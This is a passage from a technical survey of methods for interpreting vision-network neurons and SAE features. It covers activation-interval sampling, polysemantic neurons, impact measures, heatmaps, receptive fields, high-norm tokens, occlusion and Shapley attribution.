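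The descriptions mostly fitted the images from the top 0.1%. In the top 1% and 5%, many images showed things only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of colours and other simple properties still fitted better than descriptions of objects. The comparison was by eye, without scores. It used only the best-described neurons, so it gives no estimate for a typical neuron.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the drift occurs partly because the probe set contains few images of any one high-level concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so one class makes up 0.1% of it. Even for a flawless detector of a single class, at least 450 of the 500 images in the top 1% would have to show something else. A neuron for the colour green, by contrast, has thousands of suitable images. Images that activate a neuron less strongly do differ from the top ones, but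 this need not mean that the neuron has a second function.

### A separate description for each range

La Rosa and colleagues studied activation levels more systematically with Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method introduced in the previous section. They divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five clusters. For each cluster, they searched for the formula of up to three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky", that best matched the image regions where the activation fell in that cluster. Most of their results come from the last layer of a ResNet18, probed with labelled scenes from the Ade20k dataset.

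The formulas for the lowest cluster were usually vague combinations of colours and very common things. When the researchers ran the same search on untrained networks, every cluster got formulas of this kind. They concluded that the search defaults to such formulas when activations are random, and they called a range with such a formula unspecialised. They counted the unspecialised ranges in 128 randomly chosen neurons from each of two networks.

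| Share of ranges that are unspecialised | Cluster 1 (lowest) | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In the DenseNet161 layer, activations can be negative, and values near zero fall in the middle cluster. The default formulas are concentrated in that cluster, while the most negative values have specific formulas. The absence of specific content is therefore associated with closeness to zero, which agrees with what Goh and colleagues saw in CLIP's negative pre-activations.

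Above the lowest clusters, the ResNet18 neurons often showed what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation, responding to general concepts such as buildings or sky at lower activations and to more specific objects at higher ones. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. In contrast, unit 368's activation ranges match windmills, closets and amusement parks, which share no common theme.

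Each range consists of positions within images, so a single photograph can contribute to all five. The weaker positions tend to surround the object that the strongest ones cover, and the formula for a middle range may describe an object's surroundings. Some of these weaker activations around the object could come from the method, because enlarging a coarse feature map by interpolation puts intermediate values around every peak.

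The researchers also checked by hand whether the concepts for each neuron were related. Earlier work had found 31% of neurons polysemantic at their highest activations. Over the full range, the figure rose to about 85%. Checking five ranges instead of one could explain this rise, because a neuron counted as non-polysemantic only if all its labels were related. If each range independently had the same 31% chance of containing something unrelated, 84% of neurons would count as polysemantic. The rise is therefore not strong evidence that weak activations are much more mixed than strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective and the numbers only an indication.

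### Neuron 136: snow and dogs

Five formulas of three concepts each are hard to hold in mind. The Linear Explanations method, which Oikarinen and Weng (2024) introduced in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, needs only one weighted sum. Its predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = w1 P(c1 | x) + w2 P(c2 | x) + …,

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present, taken either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP. They choose at most ten concepts per neuron, fit the weights on 70% of the probe images and test the result on images held back from the fit.

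The best-known example is neuron 136 in layer 4, the last block of a ResNet-50. The images that activate it most strongly show snow and skiing, and its explanation begins with snowmobiles, skis and sleds. At lower activations, the images mostly show dogs and dog-like animals. Methods that use only the top images describe the snow and miss the dogs. Neuron 140 in the same layer responds to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

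Neuron 136's weak response to dog images may come from snow in the background, since ImageNet contains sled dogs and photographs of huskies often have snow in them. In that case, the neuron has one function and the class labels are misleading. If it also responds to a dog on a lawn, it probably has two unrelated functions. Heatmaps of the weaker images would be a natural first check, and painting out the snow or the dog and recording the new activation would be a firmer test.

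To compare explanations over many neurons, Oikarinen and Weng correlated predicted activations with actual ones over the whole activation range. For the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's single words scored 0.19 on average and the weighted sums with SigLIP scored 0.38. They also replaced each neuron's activation with the prediction and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. A score of 1 means the prediction reproduces the neuron's effect perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the single words scored 0.02.

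Describing the whole range helps, but a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in activation, so most of what the neurons do remains undescribed. The comparison also somewhat favors the weighted sums, because they can use ten concepts instead of one and because their explanations were written with one SigLIP model and tested with another. They still did better when the test model came from a different family. However, the later study with human raters found a correlation only about half as high for the same method.

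### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

A neuron could respond to dogs at low activations without this making any difference to the network. Oikarinen and Weng therefore measured where a neuron's effect comes from. They set one ResNet-50 neuron at a time to zero and recorded what happened on each of ImageNet's validation images. The impact of neuron k on an image is

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2.

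ΔAcc is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron in place, negative if it does so only without the neuron, and zero otherwise. ΔL is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it. Each is a fraction of the network's total over all images (correct answers for ΔAcc, loss for ΔL), and a positive I means that the neuron helps. They then ranked the images by mean activation and computed the share of the total impact that falls on the top fraction β:

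Top Impact(β) = (sum of |I| over the top β of images) / (sum of |I| over all images).

Averaged over all layers, the top 10% of images had 31% of the impact, compared with the 10% they would have if every image mattered equally. The top 0.2%, the only images CLIP-Dissect uses, had 1.5%. The 15 images that activated the neuron most, which another description method called MILAN uses, had 0.26%.

These shares are small partly because each group contains few images. Dividing each share by the size of its group gives the impact per image, where 1 is the average over all images.

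| Images, ranked by activation | Share of impact, all layers | Per image, first layer | Per image, all layers | Per image, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

An image near the top of a neuron's activation range matters about 17 times as much as one near the bottom over all layers, and 32 times as much in layer 4. But ordinary images account for most of the total because there are so many of them. The top images are therefore the place to find the clearest example of what a neuron does, but understanding what would change if the neuron were gone requires looking at the rest too.

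The measure uses absolute values, so it counts harm as much as help. For example, a neuron might have an impact of +10 on each of 100 images and an impact of +0.1 or -0.1, at random, on each of the other 49,900. All its useful work happens on the 100 images, but they account for only 17% of the Top Impact because the absolute values of the small impacts add up.

Setting a neuron to zero is also a large change if the neuron is usually active. Later layers may have adapted to a typical value, such as 0.4. Zeroing the neuron then disturbs the network's computation on every image, regardless of what the image shows, and the measure attributes that disturbance to the ordinary images. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid part of this problem.

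The ranking uses each image's mean activation over positions. This makes sense in layer 4, because the network averages each channel before classifying. In the first layer, an image that produces a strong response in only one small area, like the collie in the corner, can rank low, and its impact then counts as the effect of a weak activation. This may be one reason the first layer's impact looks evenly spread.

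### The dispute over weak activations

On one view, weak activations carry further meanings that the network uses. The argument needs four premises:

1. Weak activations change the network's output.
2. The images in a weak interval share some recognisable content.
3. That content causes the activation.
4. Later layers treat the activation as evidence of that content.

The first claim has good support from the Top Impact figures and from preliminary experiments, reported by La Rosa and colleagues, in which the network used several activation ranges for its decisions. The second claim holds for some neurons and ranges, such as the dogs of neuron 136 and the middle clusters of the ResNet18, but seldom for the lowest cluster.

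The third and fourth are largely open. Dogs can be common in an interval without causing the activation, as the snow behind the huskies illustrates. The fourth is easy to check for neuron 136 because its average activation goes straight into the final classifier, which multiplies it by one weight for each class. If the weights for dog classes are clearly positive, the network uses the neuron as evidence for dogs. If they are near zero or mixed, the neuron's weak response to dogs is a side effect that the classifier doesn't use as evidence for dogs in general.

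The opposing view is that weak activations are interference or noise. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, which is known as superposition. The features then have to overlap, so a neuron will respond slightly to things it isn't there to detect. Proponents of this view conclude that weak activations have no stable content and that later layers ignore them.

Overlap between directions produces weak responses. If the layer's direction for "dog" has a component of 0.1 along a snow neuron, a dog present at strength 5 adds 0.5 to that neuron's activation. The next step in the argument is weaker, because this interference isn't random. Every strong dog image would add about 0.5, so an interval around 0.5 would be full of dog images. A coherent set of weakly activating images is therefore compatible with both views, and the second premise of the first argument can't be used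 to choose between them.

The default formulas in the lowest cluster fit the noise view well. The claim that weak activations don't affect later layers fits the evidence less well, since removing the neuron does change the outcome on ordinary images, though interference would change it too. The sign of the impact would show whether the weak activations are useful or noise. If they are useful, positive values of I should clearly outweigh negative ones within the weak intervals, most of all on images that show the supposed second meaning, whereas if they are noise, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel. Top Impact discards the sign, though the underlying measurement includes it.

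Both views also tend to leave out partial matches. The toy neuron's one function is to detect two parts together. It gives 0.2 for an image with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.2, which might show a large wheel and barely any window. A row of such images suggests a wheel detector at low activations and a car detector at high ones. This is progressive specialisation, but the neuron has no second meaning and its low activations are not noise. The street images for unit 455 look more like partial matches than like a second meaning or noise.

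Some SAE features in language models show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers had a language model rate how well pieces of text matched a feature's description at different activation levels. For a handful of easily interpreted features, text that strongly activated a feature closely matched its description, while text that activated it more weakly was more often only loosely related. The features came from a model that handles both text and images, but the ratings were of text. Because the features were chosen for their clarity, the results don't show how common the pattern is.

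If overlap between features causes most of the untidiness in weak activation intervals, those intervals should be cleaner for SAE features than for neurons, because SAEs are designed to separate overlapping directions. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* warns against assuming this. Many studies examine only the top images, so they can't distinguish a neuron whose strong activations mix several features from one that responds to different things at different activation levels. An SAE that seems to have undone superposition may only have separated those levels. The essay recommends describing images from intervals across the whole activation range.

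More recent work gives indirect evidence on vision SAEs. In the bird test by Gu and colleagues, low-activation images improved the language model's predictions, so these images evidently contained useful information. But they may have helped only by showing what strong examples have and weak ones lack, which would work equally well whether the weak images were partial matches or noise.

### Does a larger activation mean more of the concept?

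In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue against the activation-magnitude assumption, their term for the idea that a higher activation means a stronger presence of whatever the neuron detects. Nearly everyone who sorts images by activation makes this assumption. According to the paper, a rise in activation need not mean that the concept has appeared, and a negative activation can support the prediction of a concept.

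They instead infer what each neuron stands for from its direction. They train a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's space of images and words, so that each image's activations are mapped close to the image and to the name of the class the network predicted. They then apply the map to a single neuron's direction and find the closest concepts.

The test was to pick five neurons or SAE features for each ImageNet class, double their activations or set them to zero, and record the change in accuracy. Well-chosen units should raise accuracy when doubled and lower it when set to zero. One rival method picked the five units with the highest average activation on images of the class.

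| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Chosen by activation: doubled | Chosen by activation: removed | Chosen by MICLIP: doubled | Chosen by MICLIP: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, neurons | +2.27 | −8.98 | +5.32 | −17.24 |
| ViT-B/16, neurons | −0.19 | −1.43 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| CLIP, neurons | −8.05 | −23.30 | +1.10 | −1.50 |
| ResNet-50, SAE features | +4.34 | −11.98 | +3.89 | −10.99 |
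| ViT-B/16, SAE features | +3.68 | −22.77 | +5.57 | −32.04 |
| CLIP, SAE features | +0.43 | −15.94 | +5.88 | −17.70 |

MICLIP did clearly better on the ResNet-50's neurons and on the SAE features of the two transformers. On the ResNet-50's SAE features, choosing by activation was slightly better in both directions. On the neurons of the ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, MICLIP's choices had almost no effect. Removing the CLIP neurons with the highest activations does great harm, but doubling them also does harm, which suggests that many of them are important to the network in general and have little to do with the class.

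This is evidence against the version of the assumption that compares different neurons. If one neuron gives about 8 on every image and another gives 2 on dogs and 0 on everything else, ranking by average activation wrongly picks the first as the dog neuron. But within the second neuron, a higher activation still means a dog. Interval sampling only compares the same neuron's activations on different images, and the experiment doesn't test that kind of comparison.

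MICLIP can't test it either, because it measures the angle between a neuron's direction and a concept, and multiplying the activation by any positive number leaves that angle unchanged. A neuron gets the same description at an activation of 0.1 as at 9, so MICLIP can't show that neuron 136 responds to dogs at one level and snow at another.

The single-neuron studies above give mixed evidence. Neuron 140 responds to birds and unit 455 to streets across activation levels, while neuron 136 and unit 368 respond to different subjects at different levels. When the subject changes, for example from dogs at weaker activations to snow at the top, higher activation still means more snow, but a weak activation doesn't mean a little snow. Interval sampling is then more necessary, because the top images don't show the dogs. The researcher has to analyze each interval separately, state the range to which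 each description applies, and avoid averaging heatmaps across ranges. The choice of boundaries also matters more, because a row of images from a wide interval, such as the top decile in the earlier worked example, could contain both snow and dogs.

It would be worse if a neuron's activation had no consistent relation to anything in the image. The images from every interval would then look like a random draw from the probe set, and the heatmaps would highlight a different kind of region in each image. Mixing a row of random images in with the sampled rows, without telling the labeler, would reveal this.

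A neuron's activation may also track the content of an image but not the neuron's effect on the output. The intervals would then still show what the neuron responds to, but high activation on an image would no longer mean that the neuron matters there. Selecting images by their relevance to the output, covered in a later section, addresses that problem. In the ResNet-50, activation is at least a rough guide to effect, since the average impact per image falls steadily from the top 0.2% to the bottom half in every layer. The fall is steep in layer 4 and slight in the first layer, where an image from the top 0.2% has on average less than twice the impact of one from the bottom half.

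## Heatmaps of where a neuron fires

The simplest heatmap for a sampled image is an activation map, which uses values the researcher already has. A convolutional neuron's feature map contains its activation at every position, so overlaying the map on the image shows where the neuron responded. Making an activation map takes four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the neuron's whole feature map, before reducing it to one activation value.
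2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
3. Optionally, choose a threshold and drop every value below it.
4. Colour the remaining values and lay them over the image, partly transparent.

In the last layers of many classifiers, an image 224 pixels wide has shrunk to a 7×7 map, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the enlarged map by blending the four nearest cells according to their distance. If one cell has the value p and its neighbours are zero, the value at dx pixels across and dy pixels down from the cell's centre is

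p × (1 − |dx|/32) × (1 − |dy|/32).

A cell with a value of 10 therefore fades to 5 at 16 pixels to the side and to 0 at 32 pixels. The formula alone produces this soft edge, which can look like the outline of an object, and the map still contains only 49 measurements.

The enlarged map can also be misaligned with the image. Ordinary resizing puts the centre of the first cell 16 pixels from the image's edge. But in the common PyTorch version of ResNet, the padding centres the first cell's receptive field on the first pixel, and each later cell's receptive field 32 pixels beyond the previous one. The overlay then shows every hot spot about 16 pixels too far right and down.

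### How much of the image one cell sees

A cell stands for 32 pixels, but its value depends on a larger region. The theoretical receptive field is the largest area that could affect it. Each layer with a k×k filter widens the field by (k − 1) × j pixels, where j is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells of that layer's input. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 filters applied in sequence to the pixels, which have a field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. In a ResNet-18, the last four filters add 32 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 224 pixels. The full field is 435 pixels wide, so even the top-left cell of the 7×7 map can depend on nearly the whole image.

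Most of that area has little influence, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a unit's value changes when each input pixel changes slightly, and called the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Central pixels matter most because more paths lead from them to the unit. In one dimension, three layers of filters three pixels wide give the seven input pixels 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one.

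With more layers, this profile approaches a Gaussian. If all the weights are equal, its standard deviation after n layers is √(n(k² − 1)/12), while the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With 3×3 filters, the band within two standard deviations of the centre covers 36% of the theoretical width after 20 layers and 16% after 100.

The proof needs simplifying assumptions about the weights, but measurements on trained networks also found effective fields much smaller than the theoretical ones. In a ResNet trained to label street scenes, units in the top convolutional layer had a theoretical field of 505 pixels. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. Neighbouring cells in that network are 16 pixels apart, so even the effective field after training is about nine cells wide. This result is directly about hidden units, not class scores.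 But it describes the general shape of the field, and a particular neuron may depend on something off to one side in a particular photograph.

### Network Dissection

Activation maps became a way of naming neurons with Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues that keeps the top 0.5% of a neuron's values. Their probe set, Broden, combines several collections of images in which people or programs have labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Let T be the value at which a neuron's top 0.5% begins. The procedure enlarges each feature map, anchoring every cell at the centre of its receptive field to avoid the shift described above, and keeps the pixels at or above T. It then compares this mask with the labelled region for each concept, over the whole dataset:

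IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either).

IoU stands for intersection over union. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU score for that concept exceeds 0.04, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label.

The result depends on whether the map is thresholded before or after it is enlarged. *Net2Vec* (2018) uses the same 0.5% cut but applies it before enlarging the map, so a cell just above the threshold is kept whole. *ESSI* (2026), a search method for SAE features in an image generator, leaves the activations at their original size and shrinks the object's mask instead. A cell counts as part of the object if more than half its pixels do. This avoids interpolating values between cells, but it can remove small objects from the mask. On a 7×7 map, for example, an object that covers only 500 of the 1,024 pixels in one cell would be lost.

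Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels by showing people 15 images with a neuron's most strongly activating regions highlighted, so the test didn't cover weaker activations. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the automatic labels fitted 71% of the neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures that held the same information. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, which is evidence that individual neurons are better to study than arbitrary combinations of them.

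*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 bar surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only 30%. The bar is lenient, since a mask and a concept of equal area need an overlap of only 8% to pass. But the fixed cut also limits the scores. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. The paper also objects that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron for that concept, which only experiments like removing the "snow" neuron can settle.

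### Why images from weak intervals come out blank

The 0.5% cut suits the top of a neuron's range but hides most of the rest. Even if the 12,250 values above the cut in the earlier example all came from different images, more than three quarters of the 50,000 images would have no value above it. Enlarging their maps wouldn't change this, because interpolated values never exceed the largest cell. If the activation value is the maximum over positions, every image from an interval that ends below T has a blank heatmap.

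The neuron in the earlier worked example activates on 5,000 of 50,000 images, with exponentially distributed values. If it fires with equal strength on a block of nine cells in each of those images, there are 45,000 active positions, and the top 12,250 have values of at least 1.30. About 3,640 of the 5,000 images fall below this threshold and come out blank, including everything in the lowest seven deciles. If the neuron fired on only two cells per image, there would be 10,000 active positions, fewer than 12,250. T would then be zero, and a rule that keeps values "at or above T" would colour the entire image. Many SAE features are this sparse, so their natural mask is every position with a value above zero.

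Setting the threshold by interval keeps weaker images visible but has a drawback. The table shows the highlighted area under four rules for an image with only one active cell. The intervals are the eight equal-width bins used earlier.

| Threshold | Cell value 0.5 | Cell value 2 | Cell value 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.30 | 0 pixels | 290 pixels | 2,220 pixels |
| Lower bound of the interval | 4,100 pixels | 450 pixels | 0 pixels |
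| Half the interval's midpoint | 450 pixels | 860 pixels | 540 pixels |
| Half the image's own maximum | 630 pixels | 630 pixels | 630 pixels |

With the fixed cut, the highlighted region grows as activation rises, although the neuron fires on exactly one cell each time. A reader could easily mistake this for a response to larger objects. The lower bound is a poor choice here because the value of 8 is just above the bottom of its bin (7.96).

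A threshold of half the interval's midpoint gives more even results. It guarantees that something is visible in every bin but the lowest, where about 1,240 of the 3,397 images remain blank. However, colours no longer mean the same thing in different rows, since a value of 1 passes the threshold in one row and fails in another. A threshold of half each image's own maximum never leaves an activating image blank, but it makes an image with a peak of 0.01 look as convincing as one with a peak of 9.

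Gu and colleagues use another rule to decide where to edit an SAE feature. They keep the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. For the fur rug from the first section, where the activation is 2 at all 25 positions, this rule would keep 20 positions. For the collie, one position holds all the activation, so the rule would add three positions where the neuron doesn't fire to reach the minimum.

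No single threshold suits every purpose, so a sensible figure would show each image twice, once without a threshold on a colour scale shared by all rows, and once with the interval's own threshold, printed beside the activation value.

### Activation maps for patch tokens

In a vision transformer, the grid of patch-token values replaces the feature map, and the remaining steps are the same. The size of each grid cell depends on where in the system the researcher records activations. In Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, the image encoder turns an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 tokens, each covering 14 by 14 pixels. The language model receives only 256 visual tokens, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, so each one represents about 56 by 56 pixels.

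Masks and overlays can lead readers to different conclusions. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had language models describe each SAE feature from the five images that activated it most strongly. One version masked every patch where the feature was inactive, and the other laid a heatmap over the full image. They also obtained descriptions without photographs by adding the feature to the encoder's activations on a blank white picture and prompting the model to describe the picture.

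They then examined the 300 features for which the two sources of description differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In many of these cases, the blank-picture method correctly described a background, such as dense branches, while the photographs led the model to name the animal in front. With the encoder of InternVL3, this happened for 6.3% of the features with masks and 41.7% with heatmaps. These percentages don't apply to features in general, because the researchers selected for large disagreements. But pictures generated from the heatmap-based descriptions were slightly easier to distinguish from random images by the feature's activation, and clearly easier for Gemma 3. Showing a mask beside the overlay gives the reader both the location and the context.

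Other recent work turns the maps into measurements or uses them while a model runs. *Med-SegLens* (2026) overlays SAE features on brain scans and computes, for example, how deep in the tissue each feature is active. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups sparse neurons by concept and adds up each group's activations on every patch. When a question concerns a concept, the method strengthens the patches with the highest totals for that concept's group. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on a visual reasoning test from 78.5% to 81.6%. On a second model, it improved answers to questions about distance and spatial relations but made counting worse. The gains suggest that the locations carry useful information, but the method also trains extra components that may account for part of the improvement.

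Scattered active patches in a map may reflect the SAE rather than the network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, trains SAEs on randomly sampled patch vectors, with no information about which patches are neighbours. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that treating patches as independent breaks up concepts that cover connected areas. Their alternative, which models the dependence between patches, recovered known concepts in synthetic data better than standard SAEs in 96% of comparisons on average, but reconstructed fine spatial detail less well.

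These heatmaps don't work for the class token, because it has no patch to colour. Researchers often show its attention map instead, which gives the weight the class token places on each patch. That map is the same for every neuron, so it can't show where one neuron's activation came from.

### High-norm tokens in the background

Some patch tokens hold little information about the location they correspond to. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in a large DINOv2 network had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These tokens appeared mostly in uniform background areas, on patches similar to their neighbours.

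To find out what these high-norm tokens contain, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a token's position less accurately from high-norm tokens (22.8%) than from ordinary ones (41.7%). They were much better at classifying the whole image from high-norm tokens, with 85.2% accuracy on a dataset of car models, compared with 10.8% from ordinary tokens. The network seems to reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

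A neuron that responds to a type of car can therefore fire on a patch of empty sky. If the colour scale is set by the image's maximum, one such patch also makes the response on the car look faint. The 0.5% cut does not help, because it keeps fewer positions than there are high-norm tokens, so those tokens could fill the whole mask. If the maximum is taken over positions, an image may even be selected because of its background patch.

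For a few neurons, the map should show these background spots. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) identified fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an OpenCLIP network that appeared to create the high-norm tokens. The neurons' activation maps matched the tokens' positions almost perfectly, and moving their activations to other patches moved the high norms too. Someone who named these neurons from the highlighted patches would call them sky or wall detectors, but their function is to determine where the network stores information.

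Darcet and colleagues removed the high norms from the patches by training networks with register tokens, which are extra tokens that have no position in the image. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining by adding one empty token and moving the responsible neurons' activations onto it. Switching those neurons off instead lowered the OpenCLIP network's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

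Each network has to be checked to see whether it needs such treatment. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found high-norm tokens in some small networks too, but not in the small version of DINOv2. In Swin, a transformer that builds up its representation of the image in stages, high-norm tokens formed groups on coherent parts of the picture. A patch could also receive heavy attention but have an ordinary norm, so a map of the norms, drawn beside the neuron's activation map, is a more direct check than an attention map.

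In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail et al. (2026) reach a different conclusion about what the tokens contain. They trained SAEs on the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms and found mainly features for background and texture. But they used the small DINOv2, in which Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. found no true outliers, so these were probably ordinary tokens with relatively high norms. They also had a language model name each feature from the patches where it was most active, so a caption based on a patch of sky will mention sky even if the token there encodes a car.

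### When the hot spot marks the cause

An activation map shows where on its layer's grid a neuron has a high value. It also shows where in the image the cause lies, but only if the neuron's effective receptive field is small and centred on that spot. In the first layer of a ResNet, a filter covers 7×7 pixels, so the cause must lie within that square. After the first group of blocks in a ResNet-18, the theoretical receptive field is 43 pixels wide, which is still small enough for a hot spot to identify a part of an object. In the last layer, something several cells away may have caused a cell's high value.

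A version of the toy neuron with positions shows that the activation map can mislead even when the cause is nearby. Suppose its filter detects a wheel one cell to the left of centre and a window one cell to the right, and the neuron fires only when both are present. On a photograph of a car, it fires at the cell between them, so the activation map highlights the door. The neuron would fire just as strongly if the door were repainted, but would stop firing if the wheel were removed.

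In a transformer, attention lets a token use information from any patch from the first layer onwards, so its receptive field isn't limited to a small area. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, report that the patches where SAE features fire in CLIP often differ from the patches that cause them to fire.

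## Heatmaps from covering parts of the image

To find out which parts of an image cause a neuron to fire, a researcher can cover one part, run the network again and see how far the activation falls. Doing this at many places gives an attribution map, a heatmap of the regions on which the activation depends. The method's usual name is occlusion. If f(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the score of a patch p is

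score(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered).

In the grey-square experiment mentioned in the first section, Zeiler and Fergus (2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*) recorded both the class score and the activity of the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer, summed over the map's positions, for each position of the square. On a photograph of a car, the feature map depended most on the text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel. On a photograph with several objects, the feature map depended on faces and the class score on a dog. They show only three photographs, with one feature map each. These demonstrate that occlusion works on hidden neurons, but they are too few to show how often a neuron and the class score depend on different regions.

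The cost depends on the window's width w and the stride s, the distance it moves between runs. A square image W pixels wide needs

((W − w)/s + 1)²

covered copies, plus one run on the original. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel window with a stride of 8, which on a 224-pixel image makes 21² = 441 copies. Smaller windows and strides cost far more. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) averages the scores from windows of 3, 17 and 65 pixels centred on every pixel. At 224 pixels that would take about 150,000 runs per network, and the paper reports around two hours per image for its 60 model variants.

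One sweep gives maps for every neuron in a layer, because each run computes all their activations. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) does this. It saves less computation with interval sampling, since each neuron has its own set of sampled images. The paper's algorithm also adds up absolute changes, so a region that excites the neuron looks the same as one that inhibits it. Keeping the sign avoids this. Covering part of an image can raise a score. In Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), covering a truck's back bumper raised the network's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

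### Measuring receptive fields

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied occlusion to hidden neurons on a larger scale. They took the images that activated a neuron most strongly and slid an 11×11 patch of random pixels across each at a stride of 3, making about 5,000 occluded copies per image. They called the map of the resulting changes in activation a discrepancy map. They then centred each image's map on the position where the neuron activated most strongly, and averaged the maps to estimate the neuron's receptive field.

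| Layer of the scene network | Theoretical width, pixels | Measured width, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

The measured field covers almost the whole theoretical width in the first layer but only slightly more than a third in the last. The same architecture trained on ImageNet gave nearly identical widths. These are direct measurements on hidden neurons, and they agree with the gradient-based estimates of the effective receptive field in the previous section. But they come only from top-activating images, and averaging removes details specific to one image. If a neuron responded to a dog in one image partly because of a leash at the edge of the frame, the leash would appear in that image's discrepancy map but almost vanish from the average.

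### Two toy neurons

The toy neuron a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) has an activation of 1 on input A, where x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0.5. Suppose covering a part sets its strength to zero. Covering x1 leaves max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, a drop of 1. Covering x2 also gives a drop of 1, and covering x3 changes nothing, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0. They correctly show that the neuron needs both x1 and x2, but they can't be shares of the activation because they add up to 2, twice its value.

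Occlusion does worse on a neuron that needs only one of the two parts. Let

b = max(x1, x2)

and let both parts be 1. Covering x1 leaves b at 1 because x2 is still visible, and covering x2 leaves it at 1 because of x1. Both parts score zero, the same as the irrelevant x3, although covering them together would bring the activation down to zero.

Redundancy of this kind is common in photographs. The fur rug from the first section produces a value of 2 at all 25 positions of the feature map. If a small cover sets only the position beneath it to zero, the maximum is still 2 wherever the cover goes, so the occlusion map is blank. If the activation value is the mean instead, each cover lowers it from 2 to 1.92, which gives a faint, even map over the whole rug. A larger window would help but would make the map coarser.

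### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with redundancy by testing each part in combination with every possible group of the others. Let N be the set of n parts, and let v(S) be the activation when only the parts in S are visible. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and s is the number of parts in S. There is an equivalent procedure that is easier to picture. Start with everything covered, uncover the parts one at a time in random order, and credit each part with the rise in activation when it appears. The average credit over all orders is the Shapley value.

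Neuron a's activation rises only when the later of x1 and x2 appears. Each comes later in half the orders, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Neuron b's activation rises when the earlier of the two appears, which gives the same scores. Shapley values always add up to the activation on the full image minus the activation on the fully covered one, which here is 1 − 0 = 1.

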